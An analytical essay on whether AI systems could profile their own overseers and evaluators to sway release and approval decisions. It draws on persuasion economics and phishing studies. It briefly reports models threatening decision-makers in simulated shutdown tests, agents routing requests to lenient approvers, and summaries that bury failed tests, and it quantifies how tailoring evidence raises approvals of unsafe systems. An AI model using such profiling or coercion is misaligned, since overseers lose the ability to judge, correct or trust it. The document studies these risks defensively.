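# Risks of AI systems building predictive profiles of their own overseers

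## Overseers, profiles and the decisions at stake

The overseers of an AI system are the people who evaluate it, approve its actions or its release, or can restrict it or shut it down. A predictive profile is a set of facts and inferences about one named or recognisable person, used to forecast what that person will do. Advertisers, political campaigns and fraudsters have long compiled profiles of the people they want to reach. An AI system might do the same with its own overseers, and the question is how much influence this would give it over their decisions.

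Suppose a company has trained a new model, and one reviewer must decide whether to release it. The reviewer has posted about AI on public forums for years, writes dozens of messages a day on the company's chat system, and has passed or blocked eleven earlier models, with written reasons each time. The new model has read all of this, some of it in training data and the rest while working inside the company as an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions. It could have learned that this reviewer distrusts averages, always asks for the worst transcripts, and tends to approve once a certain colleague has. The company now has the model draft the summary of its own test results. Would the reviewer decide differently on that summary than on one by an equally able model that had never come across the reviewer's name?

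The case is invented, but companies already work in similar ways. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents moving through the Slack chats of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By August 2026, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

### Who the overseers are

Raters are probably the most numerous overseers. Companies pay them to compare or grade a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. One rater has very little power, since training combines the judgments of many. Safety staff are fewer, but each has more influence. They design the tests, read the alerts from monitoring systems and write the assessments that executives see. Executives and board members make the largest decisions and tend to leave the longest public record of interviews, essays and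 testimony.

Overseers also include the people who approve what agents do, which at some companies now means nearly everyone. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Instead of reading it all, they build tools that make the agents' work easier to see, and watch those. An agent could benefit from forecasting which parts a given employee checks.

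Outside evaluators are the newest arrivals inside the laboratories. Until recently they mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out why that is too late: some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and much depends on the company's own procedures and monitors, which a test of the finished model can't reach. (Apollo Research is an organisation that tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend.)

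On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a six-week pilot that starts in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*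 describes the access as not comparable to an employee's.

These outsiders can mostly just publish their findings. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions within set categories. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its findings unredacted. Apollo Research worries in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions. A model that swayed an outside evaluator would therefore change a published verdict, but it would change a release only if someone at the company acted on that verdict.

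The groups are small enough that profiling each member is practical, and many members are easy to identify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) names nine people at the UK AI Security Institute who served in its secretariat and an Apollo Research employee in its writing group. Being listed does not make someone an evaluator of any particular model, but a name and an employer are enough to start a search.

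Past verdicts are public too. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can learn from this roughly where METR thinks the threshold lies and how far its view is from Anthropic's. They learn less about METR's reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR also publishes both documents under its own name, which makes it harder to tell what any one staff member thinks.

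A company can learn more about its evaluators than the public can. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's team spent 11 weeks on the acceleration study and interviewed roughly 15 employees, so about 15 people at Anthropic know first-hand which points the evaluators press. METR also sent the company written questions for a 2025 review, and these are presumably still in its files. OpenAI must approve each of the embedded Transluce staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest, so it will have some record of who they are and what ties they have. Moving evaluators inside a laboratory very likely improves their work, but it also leaves more information about them on systems where the laboratory's agents operate. How much of that information an agent can read depends on its permissions.

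### From data to a changed decision

A profile affects an overseer's decision only if the model completes five steps, and the model can fail at any of them.

1. **Data.** The model needs records of this person. It may never have seen any, may retain almost nothing of them from training, or may mix the reviewer up with somebody of the same name.
2. **Inference.** It has to get from the records to habits and beliefs. What people post in public can be a poor guide to how they behave at work, and a verdict from a team of six shows little about any one member.
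3. **Prediction.** It has to forecast what the person will do in the case at hand. People are inconsistent, and a new model may raise problems that the old verdicts never touched.
4. **A chosen message or action.** It has to find something that would move this person and that it is able to do. A model can forecast a refusal perfectly and have no idea how to avert it.
5. **A changed decision.** The message has to work. The reviewer may be suspicious, may ask a colleague, or may have test results that the model had no hand in.

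Hypothetically, if each of the five steps has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). That is reassuring for a single release decision, but less so for an agent that asks for approvals all day, because ten independent attempts at those odds have an 84% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since a wrong inference about a person undermines every message based on it, and each failure gives someone a chance to notice. Still, the number of attempts matters about as much as the odds of any one succeeding.

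### Knowing people, knowing the test, knowing the judge

Discussions of this risk often run together several things a model might know.

A model may have learned how people in general judge, for example that they give better marks to confident, well-organised answers or that they like agreement. This is enough to produce a good deal of sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Apollo Research reports from joint work with OpenAI that models can increasingly favour graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. But a grader in training need not be a particular person, or a person at all.

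A model may also detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A model can behave well for the length of a test without any information about who set it.

A predictive profile adds knowledge of the particular reviewer. In principle, a simple way to test whether a model is using one is to replace the reviewer, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model behaves differently. If it doesn't, it was not using a profile, however well it pleased the reviewer. A model that guesses a user's politics from the wording of a question and adjusts its answer to suit is an intermediate case, because it has a profile, but one based on a single conversation.

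The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Keeping reviewers' old messages away from a model would not affect its knowledge of human nature, and would probably have little effect on its ability to spot a test. The distinction also determines what an experiment should compare. A capable model may be persuasive without a profile, so a message written with one should be compared with the best message the same model could write to a stranger.

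### Prediction, steering and honest adaptation

Prediction here means forecasting a person's decision without trying to change it. Steering means changing the decision from what it would otherwise have been. Being good at one does not imply being good at the other. A colleague may know how a stubborn manager will vote but be unable to change the vote, while a flatterer may change it despite barely understanding the manager. In simulated shutdown tests, models have threatened a decision-maker with one damaging fact, which takes hardly any forecasting.

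Prediction can also do harm when the agent doesn't steer its overseers. Suppose an agent's requests go to whichever of several employees is free. If the agent can predict which requests each employee will approve, it can time each request to reach the most lenient one. Every employee decides as they would have anyway, but the company's oversight is weaker, and it would find nothing odd in any single approval.

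Not all steering is bad. When a reviewer blocks a release after reading a clear account of a flaw, the account has served its purpose. Personalisation, or fitting a message to facts about its recipient, can also be legitimate. A model that puts the error bars first because the reviewer trained as a statistician is explaining the results at the reader's level. But it is manipulating the reviewer if it puts a failed test on page forty because the reviewer rarely reads past page two.

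A workable test is whether the message would still have its effect if the reviewer knew why the model had written it that way. The statistician wouldn't mind, and might be grateful. The reader of two pages would turn straight to page forty. Some cases remain hard, and the hardest is probably a summary in which every statement is true but the model has picked the arguments this reviewer finds most agreeable. In that case, the relevant question is what the model left out and whether the reviewer would have wanted it.

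### How to read the effect sizes

Researchers have measured parts of this chain in experiments on prediction, persuasion and phishing (deceptive messages that try to get the recipient to open a link or give something away). They report the results in units that are easy to confuse.

If 4% of people open the link in a generic message and 10% open it in a personalised one, the difference is 6 percentage points and the ratio is 2.5, which could also be reported as a 150% increase. The ratio alone can mislead because it doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 0.04% to 0.1% has the same ratio but would hardly matter. The rate also depends on the denominator. If a researcher sends 1,000 messages, a spam filter blocks 200 of them, and 80 people open the link, the rate is 8% of messages sent but 10% of messages delivered.

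The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. At 4% the odds are 4 to 96, and at 10% they are 10 to 90, so going from 4% to 10% gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. For rare events like this one, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two percentages, which here is 2.5. The gap is wider for common events. Starting from 40%, the same odds ratio leads to 64%, which is only 1.6 times as likely but a difference of 24 percentage points. Readers who take an odds ratio to mean "times as likely" will overstate the effect whenever the event is common.

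A profile's scores can correlate fairly well with people's true scores and still produce many wrong guesses about individuals. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one (or −1 if one falls as the other rises). Suppose a profile's scores for some trait correlate at 0.3 with people's true scores, and both follow a bell curve. Someone who used the profile to guess whether a person is above or below the median would be right about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. With a correlation of 0.5 they would be right about 67% of the time, and with 0.8 about 80%.

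The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Persuasion researchers often express a change of opinion as a fraction of it. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is a shift of 5 points.

An overseer's decision, however, is usually yes or no, so the effect of a shift depends on how close the overseer already was to the threshold for approval. Suppose reviewers' confidence in a model's safety follows a bell curve, each reviewer approves above the same fixed level of confidence, and a message raises everyone's confidence by 0.2 standard deviations. If the threshold is at the group's original average, approvals rise from 50% to 58%. If it is two standard deviations above that average, they rise from 2.3% to 3.6%. Most participants in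 the actual experiments were students, employees or members of survey panels, not AI evaluators, and we can't tell from a shift measured in them where a professional reviewer's threshold would be.

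## How much knowing a decision-maker is worth in theory

Economists can calculate how much someone seeking an overseer's approval gains from knowing how confident the overseer must be to give it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a sender who chooses what evidence to produce and a receiver who makes the decision. The receiver sees how the sender gathered the evidence and what it showed, updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, and acts if she is then confident enough.

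In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but he must report the findings honestly. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect investigation, she convicts only the guilty 30%. The investigation that produces the most convictions gets 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

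### The most approvals a sender can get

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a chance p that a system is safe, and approves it only if her confidence reaches a higher threshold t. If she reasons correctly, her confidence after seeing the evidence must average p across all cases, so evidence can raise it in some cases only by lowering it in others. If she approves in a share q of cases, her confidence is at least t in those cases and at least zero in the rest. The average, p, is therefore at least q × t, so q is at most p/t.

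The sender reaches this ceiling with a test that passes every safe system and just enough unsafe ones that, after a pass, the overseer's probability that the system is safe is exactly her threshold, t. If 90 of 300 systems are safe (p = 0.3) and the overseer's threshold is 0.5, the sender's best test also passes 90 of the 210 unsafe systems. Half of the 180 systems that pass are safe, and she approves 60% of all systems. For an overseer with a threshold of 0.9, the test can pass only 10 unsafe systems, so 100 systems pass and she approves 33.3%. The sender doesn't lie in either case, and both overseers know exactly how lenient their test is.

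### What the profile adds

Suppose the sender meets these two overseers equally often. If it knows which one it is facing, it picks the matching test and wins approval 46.7% of the time on average. If it doesn't know, it can use the hard test, which satisfies both overseers and wins approval 33.3% of the time. The easy test produces passes 60% of the time, but the strict overseer ignores them, so it wins approval only 30% of the time. No mixture of the two tests does better than the hard test alone, so knowing the overseer is worth 13.3 percentage points.

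Both tests pass every safe system, so all of that gain comes from approving unsafe ones, and wrongful approvals rise from 3.3% of all systems to 16.7%. The lenient overseer makes all the extra approvals. When the sender can't tell her apart from her stricter colleague, she gets a much better test than she would insist on. Once it can, the evidence she gets leaves her, by her own standards, no better off than if she had refused everything.

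With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, the same calculation gives an approval rate of 35.4% with the profile and 33.3% without it, a gain of about 2 percentage points. If both overseers had the same threshold, the profile would add nothing, whatever else it contained. A profile is useful only to the extent that overseers differ in ways that affect the decision. Its value also depends on how common each kind of overseer is. If one overseer in ten has a threshold of 0.5 and the rest have 0.9, the profile raises approvals only from 33.3% to 36%.

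This assumes a profile that is never wrong. *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) studies a sender who first consults a simulation of the receiver, such as a machine-learning model that predicts her behaviour. With each query, the sender asks whether she would act on a given message, and the answer places her threshold above or below some point. Two queries can separate four types of receiver, and ten about a thousand. In the example, one query would be enough if the simulation were accurate.

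If the profile is right only 60% of the time, approvals rise from 33.3% to just 34.7%. A correlation of 0.3 gives this accuracy when guessing whether someone is above or below the median. At 80% accuracy, approvals reach 40.7%. Below about 56%, the sender should ignore the profile and give everyone the hard test. Weak predictions about individuals are worth very little here, because a sender who mistakes a strict overseer for a lenient one loses the one-in-three chance of approval that the hard test would have given.

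### Asking the overseer instead

A sender without a profile might ask the overseer how strict she is. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) analyse a receiver who privately knows her own type and a sender who can offer a menu of tests, so that the evidence the receiver sees depends on what she reports about herself. They prove that when the decision is yes-or-no and payoffs are linear, a single test for everyone can achieve whatever the menu can.

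In the example, a lenient overseer would claim to be strict, because strict overseers get the better test. Asking therefore leaves the sender at 33.3%, and to do better it needs information that the overseer did not choose to give. According to Kolotilin and colleagues, a sender who knew the type would tailor the test to it. An evaluator's past verdicts could supply that information, and overseers who publish their reasoning reveal some of it for good reasons.

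However, Kolotilin and colleagues show in a supplement that when there are more than two possible actions, a menu can generally achieve things that a single test cannot. An overseer who can approve, refuse or impose conditions might therefore reveal something useful through her answers.

### If nobody can hold the sender to its test

So far the sender has committed to a test in advance and reported the result whatever it was. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is a fair approximation where rules enforce it, as when a drug company must submit a trial's design before gathering data. An AI system that proposes an evaluation plan for overseers to run is in a similar position, but an agent that summarizes results it has already seen is not.

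Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who cannot commit in advance, already knows the truth and can say anything, which economists call cheap talk. In equilibrium the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies, and the theory predicts that it reveals more when its interests are closer to the receiver's. A sender who wants approval whatever the truth would send the most persuasive message every time, so the message would carry no information. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, apply this to the prosecutor example, where the judge ignores the prosecutor and acquits everyone. Both overseers would likewise ignore the message and withhold approval, because their thresholds are above 0.3.

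In an intermediate case, the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this as the other standard approach to communication without commitment. If the sender already has proof of whether each system is safe, it shows the proof for the safe ones, and overseers conclude that the rest are unsafe. The sender therefore gets 30% of systems approved at any threshold.

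Commitment can also be partial. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) models a sender whose announced rule generates the message with some probability. Otherwise the sender picks the message after seeing the truth, and the receiver can't tell which has happened. Applied to the two overseers, the model implies that the lenient one responds to a pass only if the sender sticks to its rule at least 57% of the time, and the strict one only if it does so at least 95% of the time. Between those figures the sender can win over only the lenient overseer, so it would use the easy test on everyone and gain nothing from the profile.

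| What the sender can do | Approvals, threshold unknown | Approvals, threshold known |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a test and report the result honestly | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Commit, but secretly depart from the rule a fifth of the time | 30% | 30% |
| Withhold existing proof, but not fake it | 30% | 30% |
| Say anything at no cost | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the profile is useful only if the sender shapes the evidence before anyone knows the result and overseers can trust the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender does equally well if it may hide results afterwards, provided that overseers know which test it ran and can verify what it does report. The sender's power comes from choosing the test, so overseers who write their own tests take most of that power away, even if the sender knows them very well.

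Cheap talk does better when there are more than two options. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, give the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if more than 75% sure of it. The think tank prefers the second reform to the first, and either to none. It recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it isn't. The lawmaker knows this and follows that recommendation only half the time. On average the think tank does as well as if the lawmaker always adopted the first reform. If it had stayed silent, the lawmaker would have adopted neither. An AI system that prefers any of several deployments to none could presumably gain in the same way, and knowing which deployment a particular overseer leans towards would then help it.

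### Overseers with evidence of their own

When the receiver approves under the sender's best test, she is exactly at her threshold for approving. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little extra evidence would therefore be valuable to the judge. How much this helps overseers depends largely on whether the sender knows about the extra evidence.

Suppose the lenient overseer has a private check that catches 20% of unsafe systems and never fails a safe one. If the sender doesn't know about the check and offers the usual easy test, the check catches 18 of the 90 unsafe systems that passed, and approvals fall from 60% to 54%. A sender that knows how strong the check is can make the test easier and get back to 60%. The check lowers the highest approval rate the sender can reach only if it catches more than 57% of unsafe systems. Weak checks therefore protect the overseer mainly while they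 stay secret, and knowing what she looks at can be worth as much to the sender as knowing how strict she is.

A sender could also learn about such checks by watching decisions. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) gives an algorithm for a sender who sees the receiver's decisions but never her outside source. The sender's average shortfall, compared with a sender who knew the source from the start, shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Halving the guaranteed bound on it takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. The sender must also already know the receiver's preferences, and her source must stay the same throughout. An agent that sends one employee thousands of similar requests might come close to these conditions, but a reviewer who has judged eleven models offers far too few rounds.

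### Overseers who reason imperfectly

*Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) proves that the sender can do almost as well as in the standard theory against a receiver who learns from experience and only approximately picks her best response. Errors that are larger and more specific to the person could make a profile more valuable, because they add differences between people who have the same information and stakes.

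There is some laboratory evidence of such differences. Fréchette and colleagues (2022, supplement) describe sessions with 70 paid participants, where receivers guessed whether a hidden colour was red or blue. A correct reasoner would guess red whenever the evidence made it at least 50% likely. When it did, receivers guessed red only 57% of the time. The wording of the message also affected their guesses. When the evidence favoured red, they guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" and 38% if it was "blue".

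Fréchette and colleagues then estimated a personal threshold for each receiver. For 89% of them, a single threshold accounted for more than 80% of their guesses. Some were sceptical and some gullible, and only a quarter were within 5 percentage points of the correct reasoner's threshold. A profile would need to capture differences like these, and here they were visible in past choices alone. But the researchers fitted each threshold to the same guesses it accounted for, which is easier than predicting new ones. The stakes were also only a few dollars. Professional evaluators have colleagues, written criteria and time to think, so their thresholds may well be closer together.

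The human senders made limited use of what they knew. In a separate treatment with 72 participants, the payoffs raised the correct threshold from 50% to 75%. Senders responded with more informative messages, but the researchers' measure of information rose only from 0.30 to 0.42, while the theory predicted a rise from 0.25 to 0.63. Some senders kept using a strategy that would have worked at the old threshold but could not persuade a correct reasoner at the new one. An AI system able to calculate the best strategy might not make that mistake, so experiments with human persuaders could understate how much a profile would help it.

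### What the theory leaves out

The p/t ceiling holds because the overseer knows what a pass means. If a system forges the results of a test she trusts, she may approve everything, and no formula that assumes correct updating limits the damage. A false identity has a similar effect, because she misjudges who is speaking and how far to believe them. Kamenica and Gentzkow deliberately set coercion aside. A threat changes the consequences of refusing and can leave her beliefs about safety unchanged. Their model also leaves out fatigue, but a real overseer may check less carefully at the end of a long day, and a profile could reveal when that is. Personal information might be worth far more in these cases than in the example, or hardly anything if a crude lie would work on anyone. The calculation also changes when several people must agree.

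The example also shows how much the comparison group matters in experiments. If experimenters compared tailored evidence with no evidence, rather than with the best message for a stranger, they would credit the profile with 46.7 points instead of 13.3, because both overseers refuse everything when they get no evidence. Experimenters should also measure how much people's thresholds differ and how often the profile places a person correctly, because a null result could come from similar thresholds or a poor profile. They also need cases with a known right answer, because approval rates can rise either when overseers understand the evidence better or when they let more unsafe systems through.

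## Phishing experiments: what personal details add

Phishing experiments give some of the most direct evidence on whether facts about a person can be used to change what that person does. The outcome is easy to record because the recipient either opens the link or doesn't. Researchers can also test several messages on thousands of people. An attacker can send the same message to many people, which is generic phishing, or write one for a single recipient, which is spear phishing. Both depend on a pretext, the invented situation that makes the message look legitimate, such as an expiring password or a conference invitation.

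Some of the most striking phishing results compare spear phishing with something much weaker than the best message an attacker could write without knowing anything about the target. This makes personal details look more valuable than they are.

### A message from a friend

In April 2005, researchers at Indiana University emailed students a link to a website that asked for their university username and password, although its address clearly wasn't the university's. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) reports that 349 of 487 targeted students (72%) entered valid credentials when the email seemed to come from a friend. When the same email came from an invented person with a university address, 15 of 94 (16%) did.

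The researchers had found the friendships on social networking sites. Knowing the name of one of each student's friends was enough to raise the success rate by 56 percentage points. The researchers changed only who seemed to be asking. They didn't infer anything about the students' personalities or adapt the wording, which makes this an unusually clean comparison.

It is less clear whether the effect would be as large in other people. The students were 18 to 24 years old, had disclosed a lot about themselves online, and had no warning. Technology students, who are probably the most similar to AI evaluators, did better than the rest, but 36% of them still gave their credentials to the supposed friend. The figure for science students was 80%.

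The details didn't have to make sense. Because of a coding error, another 260 students got a message that appeared to come from themselves but carried someone else's name, and 53% of them still entered their credentials.

An AI system could use this method only if it could pose as someone the overseer trusts. Jagatic and colleagues note that if people routinely signed their email digitally, many of the students would have realised that their friends hadn't sent the messages. This defence works even if the attacker knows who a person's friends are.

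The channel matters as well as the sender. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth, in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, sent more than 1,200 students a message from a nonexistent person with a link to party pictures. Of those who got it by email, 20% clicked, compared with 42.5% of those who got it on Facebook. Students most often said they clicked out of curiosity, and next most often because the message fit what they expected. Burda, Chotza and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Effectiveness of Tailored Phishing Techniques in Industry and Academia*, ran an experiment on 747 employees of a university and a consultancy. In highly tailored phishing, the usual persuasion techniques made much less difference, but how the message was delivered could triple its success.

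An agent that works inside a company already sends requests to its overseers through channels where they expect them. This gives it much of the legitimacy that a phisher has to fake, so personal details may help it less than they help a phisher.

### Early results with AI-written messages

Language models made it cheap to research each target and write to them individually. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 test of such emails on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities and divided into four groups. For two of the groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email. In one of these groups, 54% of people clicked. In the other, where the researchers could correct the profile or the email first, 56% did. The click rate was also 54% for emails written by human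 experts, and 12% for a control email.

With about 25 people in each group, one person changes a group's click rate by about 4 percentage points. The true click rate for the fully automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. Participants had also signed up for a study of "targeted marketing emails", so they had more reason than usual to open the emails.

The control email was weak because it was spam from the researchers' own inboxes, reworded until email programs stopped blocking it. The 42-point gap therefore shows how much better a well-written, personalised email did than reworked spam, but it is little evidence of what the personal details added on their own.

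The comparison with the human experts is more informative. The experts posed as a researcher at a top university and offered a place on a multidisciplinary project. Their email drew only on what most people in the group had in common, whereas the AI tool used each person's own projects, interests and collaborators. The two did equally well, but a formatting error changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who got those, 72% clicked, which leaves about 5 clicks among the other 13. With numbers this small, the experts' correctly formatted email could have been much worse than the AI emails or just as good.

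The study shows that the AI tool could usually collect the personal details it needed. It produced an accurate and sufficiently detailed profile in 88% of cases, found the right person but little useful information in 8%, and profiled the wrong person in 4%. Participants had given their university and field when they signed up, which made the task easier. About 40% of people in the AI groups said that the personal content had made them trust the email more, compared with about 20% in the expert group, although people don't always know why they clicked.

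### A test on 7,741 university employees

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested AI-written spear phishing across TU Braunschweig, a German university. They presented the results in August 2026 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer-security conference. The 7,741 participants were university employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. The experiment was part of the university's compulsory phishing training. A week before it started, employees received material on how to spot phishing and notice of the exercise, without exact dates.

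The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on 4,010 people. Language models wrote individual emails to 3,310 of them, and a human wrote individual emails to another 100, chosen at random. The remaining 600 got one of two generic emails, as did the 3,731 employees for whom the search found nothing. A human wrote one of the generic emails, a password-reset message for the university's file-sharing service. GPT-4o wrote the other, an invitation to take a survey about internal communication.

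Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 10.0% for AI-written spear-phishing emails and 24.2% for human-written ones. Generic emails got 3.7% when written by AI and 4.1% when written by a human. Each AI-written spear-phishing email cost about $0.03 and took about 45 seconds to produce, compared with seven minutes for a human-written one.

The researchers had exempted their emails from the university's spam filter. When they tested the filter separately, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. A language model may be a better filter. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to rate how suspicious various emails were. It flagged all of the AI-written phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to tell how often it would raise false alarms in a real inbox.

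The low cost matters most to criminals with thousands of targets. An AI system studying six evaluators could spend thousands of times as much on each.

### How much of the gain comes from personal details

Czybik and colleagues put the gain from personalisation at a factor of 2.74. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives 2.4. Based on the counts in the paper, the two figures appear to come from different comparisons. The 2.74 matches the click rate for all personalised emails, including the 100 written by a human, divided by the rate for all generic emails. The 2.4 matches the rate for AI-written spear phishing divided by the rate for the generic human-written email.

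The percentages also have different denominators. The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the 3.7% and 4.1% are shares of emails delivered. As a share of delivered emails, the figure for AI-written spear phishing is 10.4%, so the 10.0% slightly understates the effect.

A more serious problem is that the spear phishing and generic emails went to different people. Only employees with public information got spear phishing, but 85% of the generic emails that arrived went to employees without any. These two groups may differ in many ways. For instance, 17% of the emails to people without public information never arrived, compared with 4% of the AI-written spear phishing, so the group without public information probably included more abandoned accounts, and perhaps more working mailboxes that hardly anyone reads.

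The researchers had anticipated this, and the 600 people with public information who got generic emails allow a fairer comparison. Clicks as a share of delivered emails were as follows.

| Employees | AI-written spear phishing | Generic, AI-written | Generic, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 7.6% (7 of 92) | 3.3% (3 of 91) |
| Medium profile | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 7.2% (6 of 83) | 6.1% (6 of 98) |
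| Long profile | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.6% (5 of 89) | 5.3% (5 of 94) |
| All with public information | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 4.9% (14 of 283) |
| No public information | none sent | 3.2% (47 of 1,471) | 4.0% (65 of 1,635) |

Among people with public information, the two generic emails had a combined click rate of 5.9%. Spear phishing added about 4.5 percentage points, making a click 1.8 times as likely. Allowing for chance, the true gain is probably between 2 and 7 points. The generic AI email did better than the human one in this group, and compared with it alone, spear phishing added 3.6 points, or a factor of 1.5. That comparison depends on only 18 clicks in the control group, so the true gain could be close to zero or as high as 7 points.

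Even this comparison is imperfect, because the pretexts differed. The spear phishing emails were mostly conference invitations, offers of collaboration and similar academic business. The generic emails were about a password and a survey, and the university had used password messages in its phishing training in an earlier year. Perhaps one well-written conference invitation, sent unchanged to every academic, would have worked nearly as well as thousands of individual ones. A cleaner experiment would use the same invitation with and without personal details.

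The experiment may also understate what a profile can do. The employees knew test messages were coming. The language models were small enough to run on a single graphics card and much weaker than the leading commercial ones. In an informal trial with a few volunteers, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT produced better profiles.

The human-written emails are probably the best indication of how much better the models' emails could have been. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing, using the same kind of public pages and the same invented senders as the models. Of the 99 people whose emails arrived, 24 (24%) clicked, compared with 10% for the models' emails. That 14-point gap is about three times the gain from replacing generic emails with AI-written spear phishing. One person wrote all 100 of the human emails,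 and the true click rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 34%. But if a current model can write as well as that researcher, the 10% figure is badly out of date.

### Why people with long profiles clicked least

Employees with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3% of the spear-phishing emails that reached them, compared with 12.7% for those with short profiles and 12.1% for those in between. This is surprising, because more information should help an attacker. Each group had more than a thousand people, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

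Czybik and colleagues think the models lost the details. When the models had a lot of text about someone, the profiles they wrote shared fewer words with it. The emails were also slightly less faithful to these long profiles. The typical email reused 17% of the profile's words, compared with 18% for shorter profiles, and 70% of the emails had little or no overlap with the profile's most common words, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

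These differences look too small to have halved the click rate. Profile length may also explain part of them. An email has limited room, so it will usually reuse a smaller share of a long profile than of a short one. Seventeen percent of a long profile is more words than 18% of a short one, so the emails based on long profiles may have contained just as many personal details as the others. The measures also count words without checking whether the details were true or relevant.

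General wariness probably explains little of the drop among people with long profiles. Many of them are presumably senior academics, who get a lot of unsolicited email and may be warier of all of it. But they clicked on 5.5% of the generic emails that arrived, close to the 6.0% among people with short and medium profiles. Personalisation added about 6 percentage points for people with short or medium profiles and about 1 point for people with long ones. These gains are rough, because there were only 32 clicks on generic emails across all three groups.

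Another possible explanation is a narrower kind of wariness. Established researchers constantly get invitations to dubious conferences and proposals from strangers who claim to admire their work, so they may have learned to ignore the pretexts that the spear phishing used. Their responses to a generic message about a password or a staff survey would not reveal this. This explanation would fit the numbers better than the other two, but nobody has tested it. Long profiles also give a model more opportunities to include something that the recipient knows is wrong.

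Researchers could test this by sending people with long profiles some emails based on the full profile and others based on a few well-chosen facts from it. If the second kind worked much better, the problem would lie with the models. The click rates for the human-written emails might already offer a clue, but Czybik and colleagues report only a single overall rate and don't break it down by profile length.

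Senior AI evaluators and executives are probably more like the people with long profiles than the others, since they publish, give talks and get a lot of email from strangers. Details from the public web added little for people with long profiles here. That is mildly reassuring about small models that work from web pages, but much less so about a capable model that has read an evaluator's internal messages and knows what they are working on this week.

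### Which details help

A survey experiment varied the amount of detail more carefully. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States for facts about their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails to them. Each person rated up to eight emails, for 1,436 ratings in all. Participants knew the emails were simulated, and no links worked. They said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

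| What the model knew | Would open the link | How convincing (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% | 56.6 |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% | 59.5 |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% | 60.7 |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% | 64.3 |

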